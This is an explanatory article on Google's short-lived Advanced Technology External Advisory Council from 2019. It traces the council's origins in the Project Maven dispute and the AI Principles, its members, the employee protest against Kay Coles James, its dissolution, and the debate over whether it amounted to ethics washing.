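# Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and its collapse in 2019

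## What was the council, and what was it meant to do?

The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) consisted of eight people from outside Google whom the company chose to advise it on difficult questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, after a staff revolt over who sat on it. The members never met, according to The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019).

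The council could advise Google but could not make Google act on its advice. Google meant it to work alongside an internal system for reviewing AI projects, and that system grew out of a dispute over a military contract.

### Project Maven and the AI Principles

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract with the US Department of Defense for Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyse drone video. Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018, and by mid-May employees were resigning over it (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). More than 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and stay out of the business of war. At least a dozen left, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff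 that Google would let the contract run out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Google announced the council in March 2019, the same month the contract was due to end.

Press accounts differed on what the software was for. A Bloomberg story in Fortune described tools for analysing footage, while an Associated Press story in The Washington Times (2018) described algorithms that would interpret video and improve the targeting of drone strikes. The difference matters for any rule a company might write after such a protest, because a ban on building weapons could still allow the company to sell software that helps aim them.

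Google published its rules on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene's announcement, and called them its AI Principles. The company was under pressure by then, and Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, tied the new rules directly to the months of argument over Maven. In the text, Google set seven objectives for its AI applications: they should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other six. It then named four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

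- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies meant for ends that breach broadly recognised principles of human rights and international law.

These exclusions left a good deal open. Under the heading of overall harm, Google allowed itself to go ahead with a risky project if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It also said that it would go on working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Whether a second Maven would have been acceptable under the weapons clause is hard to say: a tool for sorting video probably would, a tool for improving strikes probably would not, and reporters had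 described the one contract in both ways. (Google rewrote the principles in February 2025 and dropped the bars on weapons and surveillance, as *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* describes.)

### Google's internal review

In a December 2018 progress report, Google called the principles "intentionally high-level" and described the three groups that decided how they applied in each case. A responsible innovation team did the daily work and the first assessments. Its members included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, provided technical and other specialist knowledge. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases, including decisions that affected several products. 9to5Google pointed out that Google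 did not name the leaders or members of any of these groups.

Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, describes how reviews work. Any team can request one. The reviewers identify which principles apply, estimate the scale of the possible benefits and harms, and use earlier decisions as precedents. They then decide whether Google should pursue the application, but executives decide if it affects several products. Reviewers may also recommend technical tests and other changes, and they consult trusted outside advisers "if necessary".

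By December 2018 Google had carried out more than 100 reviews, and it said most of the projects fitted the principles. Reviewers had some work modified, such as research on visual speech recognition (lip-reading software), to spell out the model's limits and its uses for people with disabilities. In a small number of cases Google held a product back, such as a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let other companies build Google's face recognition into their own products. Google said it wanted to work through the technology and policy questions first.

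Everyone in this structure answered to Google or Alphabet. In the same progress report, Google promised to add an external advisory group of experts from several disciplines. It had already begun recruiting. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who became one of the eight members, dates her appointment to that month, more than three months before the public heard of the council.

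### The announcement and the terms

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs, presented the council at EmTech Digital, a conference that MIT Technology Review held in San Francisco. The council would advise on Google's AI Principles. Walker had overseen the writing of the principles and afterwards became chair of the company's own Advanced Technology Review Council, according to re:publica's speaker biography, *Kent Walker*.

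On stage, Walker said the council's purpose was to "question our assumptions and develop our thinking on AI", and that Google wanted to sit down with the members "and see what agenda they want to set" (ITPro, *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*). Walker (2019) was more specific in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, saying that the council would consider some of the most complex challenges arising under the AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members would serve during 2019, meet four times starting in April, and speak for themselves rather than their institutions. Walker called this the "inaugural" council, so Google presumably expected others to follow.

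A public report was also planned, but accounts of it vary. A Reuters story, published in The Star as *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics* (2019), said the council would publish a report at the end of the year. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) described several reports, with feedback on particular Google projects. Walker had promised only a summary, apparently to be published by Google: "We plan to publish a report summarizing the discussions". He also encouraged members to share "generalizable learnings" in their other work, which suggests that the details of Google's projects would have stayed private, though he did not say so.

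Walker did not mention pay. Bryson (2025) lists her seat as unpaid in a curriculum vitae. While the council still existed, Kelsey Piper described the role in general as unpaid in *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, an article for the news site Vox.

At the conference, Rashida Richardson, director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to Google's reliance on the word "appropriate" and asked who was defining it. The word occurs six times in the principles, counting one "appropriately". Walker answered that the council was there to make such discussion more defined, Packt Hub reported, and added that more than 300 people at Google were looking at fairness in machine learning.

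VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) called the council an apparent attempt to fend off criticism of private companies' AI work, and noted that Amazon had announced $10 million for research on AI fairness a day earlier. It also cited a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which close to 60 per cent of the general public wanted a "public body" to impose policies on AI development, while only 15 per cent wanted the industry to regulate itself. Google chose the council's members and terms itself, so the council was not the kind of public body that most respondents wanted.

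### The eight members

Google published short descriptions of the members in Walker's post and fuller biographies in a separate document, Google (2019). The table lists the positions they held at the time.

| Member | Post in March 2019 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Professor of information technology and public policy, Carnegie Mellon University | Behavioural economics, privacy |
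| Bubacarr Bah | Senior researcher, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa; assistant professor, Stellenbosch University | Applied and computational mathematics |
| De Kai | Professor of computer science and engineering, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Language processing, machine learning |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive, Trumbull (automation and drones) | Industrial engineering, unmanned systems |
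| Joanna Bryson | Associate professor of computer science, University of Bath | AI, psychology, AI ethics |
| Kay Coles James | President, The Heritage Foundation | Public policy |
| Luciano Floridi | Professor of philosophy and ethics of information, University of Oxford | Digital ethics |
| William J. Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Diplomacy, foreign policy |

Five of the eight were academics, and several had spent years on the questions Walker had named. Acquisti ran experiments on how people make decisions about their privacy. Floridi chaired the data ethics group at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Bryson had helped write a set of Principles of Robotics for the UK's research councils in 2010 and had advised the Red Cross on autonomous weapons. De Kai had built one of the earliest translation services on the web and thought public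 discussion of AI was far too timid. In an interview about a week after his appointment, the South China Morning Post's *People need to wake up to dangers of AI*, he called AI "the single most disruptive force that humanity has ever encountered".

The other three came from government, policy and business. Burns had spent 33 years in the US Foreign Service, including three as ambassador to Russia, and had risen to deputy secretary of state. James had served under both Presidents Bush and a governor of Virginia. Google called the Heritage Foundation a conservative think tank in its fuller biography of James, but Walker left out the word "conservative" in the blog post and listed the foundation's interests as free enterprise, limited government, individual freedom and national defence. Neither Burns's biography nor James's mentions work on AI. Gibbens had trained at the US Air Force Academy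 and managed engineering and logistics for Air Force One and the Global Hawk drone, and her company worked in energy and defence. Gibbens's company and James's positions drew objections within days.

Bryson accepted with some reservations. In a statement for the University of Bath's *Joanna Bryson joins new Google AI ethics advisory council*, she named the concentration of wealth, data and talent in "tech giants" as one of the great challenges of AI ethics. She said she was honoured to be asked, "although also concerned about the challenges".

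### What Google told Bryson

Much of what is known about the council's intended work comes from *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*, a blog post Bryson wrote within days of Google ending the council in April 2019. Bryson wrote that the first meeting had been a few weeks away, and that a whole day of it was set aside for a draft policy on face recognition. Google's staff would present the draft and the members would "stress test" it by looking for weak points. She estimated that this day was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from members, which puts the year's commitment at about four days at most.

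The topic followed from the internal reviews, since Google had already held back its facial recognition API while it worked on the policy questions. Bryson found the people she spoke to at Google "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. She wanted to ask whether the draft covered only faces or also other signals that software can use to learn about people, such as their posture, their laughter, or how they use a pen on a tablet. This is the most concrete example available of what the council might have contributed. Google had chosen at least the first agenda item itself, which qualifies Walker's remark about letting members set the agenda.

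Bryson also reported the criteria Google said it had used to pick the eight members. Google wanted people who knew things that it did not know or do in-house. It wanted a broadly diverse group, without anyone representing a particular class of people. Members had to be very likely to speak forcefully and critically, whatever the implications, but also able to sit down with others, listen, and change their minds when they learned something new. Bryson argued that the council was never an "ethics board", though much of the press called it one, and that there was no reason for every member to know about ethics or machine learning.

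This is one member's secondhand account, so it needs some care. Bryson was repeating what Google employees had told her, and she seems to have asked them once the council was already lost, when Google had reason to present its choices as considered ones. She also said she believed the council would have done good. Her account does fit the published list, which mixes technical specialists with people whom a technology company would be unlikely to employ. However, she had no part in choosing the members. She learned the others' names from an email, apparently after she had agreed to serve, and put off looking them up because she was busy.

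### What the council lacked

The council had no power over Google's decisions. Bryson said explicitly that Google never meant it to have executive control, and Walker promised only that its "diverse perspectives" would "inform our work". Internal reviewers and senior executives kept the authority to approve, change or stop a project, a contrast The Star drew in its headline about the board "with actual power".

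Google published no criteria for choosing members. Walker listed each person's expertise but did not explain why Google had picked these eight, who had chosen them, or whether anyone outside the company had a say. The four criteria became public only through Bryson, after Google had dissolved the council.

Walker also did not commit Google to responding to the council's advice. If the members had found a serious flaw in the face recognition policy, nothing in the announcement would have required Google to fix it or to explain publicly why it had not. Walker did not mention any right for members to request documents or examine projects that Google had not brought to them, so they would have depended on the company for their knowledge of its work. Even before the council ended, critics argued that a body of this kind was too weak to be useful.

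## How did it fall apart in nine days?

The council ended over a dispute about its members, though some critics also objected to its lack of power. Employees and outsiders objected to two members, Kay Coles James and Dyan Gibbens. A third, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council three days after an open letter against James appeared.

### 26 to 29 March: the first objections

Complaints began on Twitter on the day of the announcement. The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019) quoted one tweet as a "pithy summary". In the tweet, Eerke Boiten praised Acquisti, Joanna Bryson and Luciano Floridi for their expertise, then described Gibbens and James as "a drone firm Ivanka fan, and a think tank bigot". Critics of James objected to her remarks on transgender people and immigration, and to the Heritage Foundation's record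 on climate change.

Some AI experts and activists called on Google to remove Gibbens because of her military work. She ran the drone company Trumbull Unmanned, and she and her co-founders had previously worked on US military drones, according to *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week* (2019). Her appointment could look like a step backwards so soon after the dispute over Project Maven. Walker could have argued in his announcement that she knew the field and that the AI Principles still allowed Google to do some work for armed forces, but he did not. Piper reported on 3 April that Gibbens, like James, was the subject of a petition, but the press paid it far less attention and the open letter of 1 April did not name her.

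Inside Google, the argument was mostly about James. The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation* quoted messages from internal boards in which employees called her "intolerant" and described her inclusion as "horribly negligent or outright malicious". They worried about what she might say about Google's technology, since AI systems could already work worse for minorities. One employee accused James's side of thinking that some people at Google "either do not or should not exist". Others defended the appointment, some because they wanted more views in the discussion and some because they thought the council was probably "a political creation" that needed a conservative on it. Their opponents called this pandering.

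People on Twitter also criticised the other members for agreeing to serve. Bryson answered on the first day that her knowledge was "more useful than my level of fame is validating", meaning that she expected to do more good by advising Google than harm by lending it her name. She said she had challenged Google before about some of its associations, and that the company said it needed diversity to convince society broadly, including the Republican Party. She doubted that she could "secure anything against a $1T company".

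### 30 March: Acquisti declines his seat

On Saturday 30 March, Acquisti announced on Twitter that he would not serve. He wrote that he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI, but added, "I don't believe this is the right forum for me". He gave no other reason. He did not reply to The Japan Times (2019) and declined to say more to Fortune (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*).

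The timing suggests that the row over James contributed to Acquisti's resignation, and the employees who wrote the open letter two days later said that a professor had resigned "in the wake of the controversy". Acquisti did not mention James, Gibbens or the protests. He could equally have resigned over doubts about the council's powers or about Google. Gizmodo Australia called it unclear whether the backlash had influenced him, and it remains unclear.

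He was also the only member known to have withdrawn. Some later accounts suggest that several members resigned. Futurism wrote that "other panelists started to resign", and Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019) said that "other members" had quit in protest. But the passage of the letter that Boing Boing reprinted mentions only one professor. Piper counted one withdrawal on 3 April, the day before the council closed, and Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019) also counted one later that month. Seven members therefore still held seats when Google closed the council, including both members the protesters wanted removed.

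### 1 April: the open letter

On Monday 1 April, a group of employees calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter on the blogging site Medium. They asked Google to remove James but did not ask it to abolish the council.

They began with James's record, calling her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and linking to several of her tweets as evidence. They wrote that by choosing her, Google had shown that its idea of ethics put "proximity to power" above the wellbeing of transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants. This went against values the company had publicly committed to.

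The employees also objected to Google's defence that James was there for "diversity of thought", which their letter attributed to an unnamed person who "took credit for appointing James". They called this a "weaponization of the language of diversity". They argued that companies talk about diversity to bring in people they have shut out, and that Google was now using the word to justify giving a seat to someone they believed wanted to keep those people out. They also argued that a seat on the council "elevates and endorses her views" and implies that those views deserve a place in Google's decisions.

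The employees then connected James to AI. They wrote that the harms of AI "are not evenly distributed" and follow older patterns of discrimination. Their examples were systems that do not recognise transgender people, that do not "hear" more feminine voices or "see" women of colour, and that help police carry out surveillance, profile immigrants or automate weapons. They concluded that if these groups bear most of the risk, Google should put representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making". An employee who had helped to draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI "doesn't fail for rich white men working at tech companies".

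Two of these steps are open to dispute. The first is the claim that a seat amounts to an endorsement. A company can ask someone for advice without agreeing with them, and an adviser who only confirms what the company already thinks is of little use. But Google had publicly named just eight people to advise it on AI, so a seat did carry some prestige. Google introduced James as a public policy expert, and the employees had reason to ask what she knew about AI. The second is the call for representatives. Google told Bryson that it had deliberately avoided members who stood for a particular class of people. The employees and Google therefore disagreed about what an outside council was for, and removing James would not have settled that.

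Early outside supporters who also signed included Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League; Safiya Umoja Noble, who researched information and race at the University of California, Los Angeles; and the writers Naomi Klein and Rebecca Solnit. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, co-founders of the AI Now Institute, signed too.

Liz Fong-Jones, who had co-founded the employee group Trans@Google and left the company earlier that year, also signed. She told Kowitt that employees had been asking Google to involve marginalised people and its own staff in discussions of AI, and that Google had done the opposite. Some employees also saw the appointment as a sign of how Google regarded them. CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* quotes one of the organisers, a Google engineer, who said they used to feel Google "had the backs of trans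 employees".

### What James and Heritage had said

James had recently opposed new legal protections for transgender people. The Equality Act, introduced in Congress on 13 March 2019, would have banned discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity nationwide. In tweets that CNN quoted, James wrote that the bill was "anything but equality" and would let "biological males" into all women's bathrooms and sports teams. In another tweet, quoted by The Verge, she wrote of "powerful nations" pushing "the radical redefining of sex".

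The foundation she led was campaigning on the same issue. On the day the bill was introduced, Emilie Kao, who ran the Heritage Foundation's centre on religion and civil society, warned in *Heritage Expert* (2019) that the bill would impose "a single viewpoint on sexual orientation and gender identity". On 25 March, the day before Google announced the council, Kao (2019) argued at more length in *H.R. 5 Is No Act of Equality* that the bill would let the government punish doctors, parents, businesses and charities that disagreed with it, and would stop local communities from deciding who could use single-sex facilities.

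The clearest primary source for James's views on immigration is her statement of 15 February 2019, published as the Heritage Foundation's *Kay Coles James* (2019), responding to President Trump's declaration of a national emergency at the Mexican border. She said the border had long lacked adequate security, and described caravans of migrants intent on entering illegally or exploiting "legal loopholes like our broken asylum system". She blamed Congress for the situation, and thought the emergency declaration was constitutional but "a dangerous precedent for future administrations".

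James had clearly taken the policy positions that the employees objected to in their letter. Whether those positions make her "anti-trans" depends on how one reads opposition to the Equality Act. The employees saw it as hostility to people who needed the law's protection, while Kao presented it as a defence of women's safety, parents' rights and religious freedom. The employee who spoke to MIT Technology Review went further and said that James "denies trans people exist". The tweet about redefining sex comes closest to that but does not say it outright. The evidence for "anti-immigrant" is thinner, at least in the February statement, which discusses only illegal entry and asylum.

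James (2019) rejected the labels in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, first published in The Washington Post a week after the council ended, and accused the employees of "name-calling and character assassination". She wrote of her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family", and recalled the abuse she had suffered at 12 as one of the first black pupils at a white school in Richmond, Virginia. She did not discuss the Equality Act or the border. The Heritage Foundation's senior fellow for technology policy wrote in *If Google Had Listened to a Conservative* that the petition had "grossly misrepresented" James and that its signatories seemed to equate conservatism with bigotry.

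### How many people signed

Published totals for the letter differ widely, mainly because people kept signing it until the council ended. Boing Boing reported 172 employees in a headline on 1 April. At 5:30 pm Eastern time that day, MIT Technology Review counted 855 employees and 143 other people. CNN reported the organisers' figure of more than 900 employees by midday, which is higher than the later count, perhaps because the organisers had received names that they had not yet posted. The organisers told The Verge that more than 1,600 employees had signed by the end of Tuesday 2 April.

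On 4 April the organisers announced that more than 2,300 employees and more than 300 outside supporters had signed. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) gives the most exact late count, 2,476 employees. That is consistent with the "nearly 2,500" that MIT Technology Review later reported in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. James wrote of more than 2,500 signatures, a figure that may include people outside Google. More employees had signed the letter against Project Maven, but this one had been public for only three days when Google dissolved the council.

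### 3 April: Floridi and Bryson stay

On Wednesday 3 April Floridi wrote on Facebook that he had "personally recommended" that Google remove James, according to Business Insider. He had not known who the other members would be, and he thought Google had "misjudged" what representation meant, as The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) reported. "I wish Google had never asked Mrs Coles James to advise it," he wrote. But he kept his seat because he still thought the council was a good idea and, since Google had asked for his advice too, he meant to use his place to support "the voice of reason and knowledge". He said he might have to resign later if he made no difference, but he saw no sense in doing so "before even trying".

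Bryson also stayed, and was less willing to single James out. When someone on Twitter questioned the appointment, she replied that she knew "worse about one of the other people", without naming the person. She told The Register that week that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions, and that she would have tried to change James's mind in meetings. She also criticized Google. According to DIGIT, she told the Telegraph, "I don't think they have done a very good job," and said she did not understand the lack of transparency over an ethics board.

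Both hoped to influence Google, or James, by serving on the council. The open letter was based on the view that meeting with James would itself give her views a standing they should not have. The council never met, so neither view could be tested.

The other four members, Bubacarr Bah, De Kai, William Burns and Gibbens, appear to have kept out of the argument. Press coverage quotes none of them on it, even though Gibbens was herself a target. The Register asked James and the other members for comment after the closure and reported no replies. Their silence does not show what they thought of James or whether they would have stayed.

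### 4 April: Google ends the council

Google seems to have intended to keep James at first. According to *Google ends controversial AI advisory board*, a source told Axios that the company planned to do so because it wanted a range of voices and valued her free-market outlook. Keeping her would anger employees, but removing her would anger conservatives, many of whom already distrusted the company.

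On Thursday 4 April, Google told Vox that it was ending the council, and Vox broke the news in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019). Google added the same statement to the top of Walker's original post. It wrote that it had become clear that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", so it was "going back to the drawing board", and it promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions". Google did not mention James, Gibbens, Acquisti or the letter, or explain what about the environment had made the council unworkable.

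The organisers claimed the closure as a victory, although they had asked Google to remove only one member. "ATEAC is over, and we did this together," they wrote on Twitter (quoted in Common Dreams, 2019). Bryson publicly criticised the decision the next day. When Business Insider asked Google about her criticism, a spokesman replied with the statement the company had already issued.

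## Why did it fail: its members, its powers or Google's handling?

People who followed the dispute blamed the choice of Kay Coles James, the council's lack of power, Google's handling of the appointments and the protest, and its wish to please conservatives in Washington. An explanation has to account for both the employees' revolt and Google's decision to close the whole council, but most of these causes explain one better than the other.

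### The choice of James

The employees thought Google was wrong to appoint James. Their letter, as quoted in The Federalist (2019), ended by objecting to "someone committed to trans erasure" in such a role. Luciano Floridi, a fellow council member, said that asking for her advice was "a grave error" in a statement reprinted in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019).

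Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, gave a fuller version of the argument when MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong. He expected politically marginal groups to suffer the worst harms when software classifies people and makes decisions about them, so an adviser's attitude to those groups bears directly on the work. In Metcalf's view, Google had let "viewpoint diversity" outweigh what he called James's "open hatred of transgendered people", and so had not thought about what governing technology justly requires. "Hatred" is stronger than James's published statements, but her opposition to legal protection for a group that AI systems already serve badly would be enough to raise the concern.

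Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group at Cal Poly, had a different complaint about the members from the one thousands of employees signed. He counted one philosopher among the eight and compared this to setting up a council on AI law with a single lawyer. His objection applied to William Burns and Dyan Gibbens as much as to James.

James wrote in the Washington Post that Google had "given in to the mentality of a rage mob". She had joined the council partly to test her thinking on people who might disagree with her. She argued that the other members had lost the chance to question her about what they might see as a contradiction between her policy views and her acceptance of every person. She believed they would have come to understand each other better, even if they still disagreed.

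James also believed that the employees objected to having any conservative on the council, but The Federalist, a conservative magazine that took her side, thought the protest was mainly about the Heritage Foundation's position on gender identity. The letter mostly supports the magazine's reading, although the employees also mentioned immigration. *Mob’s Push to Oust Heritage President From Google Council*, a colleague's defence of James on Heritage's own news site, The Daily Signal, pointed out that the petitioners had offered three tweets as evidence. Three tweets are thin support for such serious labels, though what James tweeted about the Equality Act matched Heritage's own campaign.

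James did not say in the article what she would have told Google about AI. Two weeks later, Klon Kitchen, the Heritage Foundation's senior fellow for technology policy, set out what conservatives would have said. He wrote that they would have disputed the view that Project Maven broke Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", and asked why Google was expanding its AI work in China while it had doubts about working with the US government. He added that they opposed needless regulation and the use of AI to discriminate illegally, for example in policing or sentencing. Some of this was relevant to the council's work, which would have included military uses of AI and its value to authoritarian states, according to Adams in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*. But if Google wanted conservative advice on AI, Kitchen would have been a more obvious choice than James, the foundation's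 president.

Bryson defended the whole selection. Once the row began, she spoke to the members she did not know, or to people who worked in their fields, and concluded that Google had "put together exactly the advisory council they wanted". She thought that people chosen for their outspokenness would have tested Google's policy well, and might even have reached a consensus. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks advisers should share a company's values, but a weaker one to Metcalf, who was asking whose interests Google put first. Google could have tried to meet his concern by adding members from the groups he had in mind, but there is no sign that it considered this.

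### A council without power

Several experts in MIT Technology Review's collection thought the council would have been of little use whoever sat on it. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wrote that ethics boards need "real oversight authority" and must be accountable to the public, which otherwise cannot tell a moral compass from "another rubber stamp". Sam Gregory, programme director at the human rights group Witness, wanted a group with the authority to refuse projects. Irina Raicu, who runs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change research or products when companies develop AI so quickly. The day before the closure, Piper had called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position" from which nobody could come to understand everything Google was doing.

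Evan Selinger, a philosopher at the Rochester Institute of Technology, traced the council's weakness to Google's AI Principles. Academics, campaigners and senior technology employees had told him that Google could interpret the principles flexibly enough to avoid giving up any long-term growth strategy, and that it had not properly defined how it would enforce them. If they were right, a council advising on the principles would have had few firm commitments to hold the company to, even with more meetings and better access.

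Others doubted that any company board could work. Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University said that such boards are "nobody's day job" and that she would rather strengthen a company's opponents. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any panel's recommendations blocking what the market demanded.

Bryson replied that these critics were judging the council by a job Google had never given it. She thought the real loss was the planned session on face recognition, since Google "presumably still has its un-stress-tested policy". She believed that everyone would be "less safe next month" as a result, especially the disadvantaged communities in whose name people had attacked the council.

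That is a large claim to base on one day's discussion of a draft, and Bryson did not identify a fault that the members would have caught. Still, a company can improve a policy in response to good criticism that it was free to ignore, and the critics of the council's powers did not say who would now provide such criticism. Their better point was that outsiders, given only a summary of the discussions, might never have learned whether Google had listened.

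### Was it ethics washing?

Ben Wagner, an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, said the council was part of a trend he called "ethics-washing", in which a company pretends to act ethically and uses ethics "as a tool to reach an end, like avoiding regulation". He was speaking to O'Brien and Lerman for *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, an Associated Press report published just after the council closed. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left the AI company Clarifai over its part in Project Maven, told them that companies that set up oversight with no power to restrain them seemed to be "doing it for the press of it all".

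Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was more hopeful. He thought such efforts were overall "a positive step rather than a fig leaf", but added that a chief executive still decides which suggestions to adopt and that it was too early to judge. Bryson, speaking before the closure, did not believe the council was just for show: "I just don't think Google is that stupid." She thought companies like Google worried about liability and wanted to show that they had done their best to build products properly before releasing them. Her explanation allows that Google wanted both good advice and to be seen seeking it.

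Google's earlier conduct supports both sides. The Verge's *The problem with AI ethics* points out that Google kept developing a censored search engine for China after publishing its AI Principles. Google said that work had stopped, though some employees disputed this. But Google had also held back its facial recognition API because its own reviewers raised questions.

Whether the council was ethics washing also depends on the definition. Wagner's involves pretence, so the answer depends on what Google intended. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, applies the term where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". The council was not a binding constraint, but neither is any other advisory body, including an honest one. The usual test, comparing the members' advice with what Google did next, cannot be applied because the members never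 gave any.

Scholars have since argued about whether the charge of ethics washing goes too far. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, contains two of the main positions. Its editor, Ben Green, writes that technology ethics in practice is vague and toothless, focuses on individual engineers and product design, and gives way to corporate incentives. Companies can therefore call themselves ethical without changing much. Green sees the dispute as one over what "ethics" covers and who has the authority to define it, and he does not reject ethics itself.

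Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar then at Harvard, opens her article in the same issue with the story of the council. She accepts much of the criticism of companies but describes an opposite mistake, "ethics bashing", which treats moral philosophy as no more than what companies do in its name. She argues that critics make this mistake when they present ethics as a rival to law or political action. One of her examples is the human rights expert Philip Alston, who joked at a conference in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics". Bietti replies that whether a company should ban facial recognition, or whether an ethics council can improve its policies, is itself a moral question. Someone who condemns ethics washing is making a moral judgement and needs moral reasoning to defend it.

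None of this justifies the council. Bietti holds that ethical inquiry loses moral value the more people pursue it for other ends, such as reputation or profit, and she concludes that corporate ethics efforts are "by and large wrong". She also argues that a diverse board is not enough if its decisions cannot constrain Google's pursuit of profit. But her argument is also a reason not to dismiss Bryson's planned questions about face recognition simply because a company had asked for them, since they could be good questions even if the council was a poor place to ask them.

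### Google's handling of the appointments and the protest

Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, blamed the people who put the council together. She told MIT Technology Review that failing to tell the members who they would be working with was "a huge mistake". She also thought people should look into a group before agreeing to join it.

Raicu wanted to know who inside Google had chosen the members. She thought the discussion "might have been different" if the company had explained its criteria and its reasons for wanting a council. An explanation probably would not have satisfied the people who wrote the open letter, who had already rejected the "diversity of thought" defence. But it would have helped the employees who supported the appointment, and writing it would have forced Google to work out in advance why it wanted James in particular.

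Google then said almost nothing while the protest grew, and by 3 April it had not answered several requests for comment from The Verge. Bryson complained to Forbes, in remarks repeated by Business Insider, that the company had "pulled the plug rather than defend themselves". She had assumed that Google had good reasons for its choices and some way of explaining or improving them. "But I was wrong, and the people who called me naive were right," she wrote on Twitter on 5 April, as Citi Newsroom reported. This is a serious criticism of how Google ran the council, because Bryson had defended it more strongly than any other member.

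Google gave a fuller explanation three months later at a Senate hearing, which del Guidice (2019) described in *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel*, also on Heritage's news site. Senator Ted Cruz told Karan Bhatia, Google's vice-president for government affairs and public policy, that the company had acted on the petition. Bhatia denied this, saying that only about 2 per cent of Google's employees had signed it and that the council had stopped being viable because "a number of members" other than James had withdrawn.

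Alessandro Acquisti is the only member publicly known to have withdrawn. Others may have told Google privately that they wanted to leave, since Floridi had said he might resign and the remaining members were facing many demands to justify staying, according to a Vox article quoted by Common Dreams. But Bhatia named nobody, and he was answering a senator who had accused Google of silencing conservatives, so he had good reason to play down the employees' influence. Even if his account is accurate, any members who withdrew after the protest began may well have left because of it.

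### Was the council meant to please conservatives?

On 1 April MIT Technology Review suggested that the council, with James and Gibbens on it, "may in fact have been designed to appease Google's right-wing critics". It pointed to the timing of the announcement, which came the day before Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, met President Trump at the White House on 27 March. *Trump Tweets About His Off-the-Book Meeting With Google's CEO* (Newcomb, 2019) described it as a surprise meeting. Trump tweeted that they had discussed "political fairness" and Google's commitment to the US military.

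The timing does little to support this inference. Pichai had planned to be in Washington that day to see General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump says he talked military, China with Google’s Pichai*. Google had invited Dunford to talk after he criticised its AI work in China. The company had also recruited Bryson by December, so it was planning the council well before that week.

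Google's longer history in Washington is better evidence. Fortune (2016) reported that after the 2016 election Google hurried to hire Republican lobbyists and advertised for a "liaison to conservative, libertarian and free market groups". The Heritage Foundation was an obvious group for such a person to approach. Google had also told Bryson that it needed to persuade the Republican Party, among others. James had worried about reports that Google's search results were biased against conservatives, and the invitation reassured her. After the council closed, she asked how Google could now expect conservatives to defend it against "anti-business policies from the left". She clearly saw political value for Google in the relationship, but this doesn't establish why Google invited her.

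The evidence makes it plausible that Google chose James for political reasons, but a wish to appease conservatives would not explain why it chose Acquisti, Floridi or Bryson. Google could also have sincerely wanted James's advice, because a company that wants people across the political spectrum to accept its AI policies has a reason to consult conservatives about them.

### Why Google closed the whole council

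The choice of James explains the protest but not the closure, because Google could have met the letter's one demand by removing her. The political explanation helps explain the closure. By ending the council, Google avoided choosing between its staff and conservatives, at least formally, although James and Cruz were still angry.

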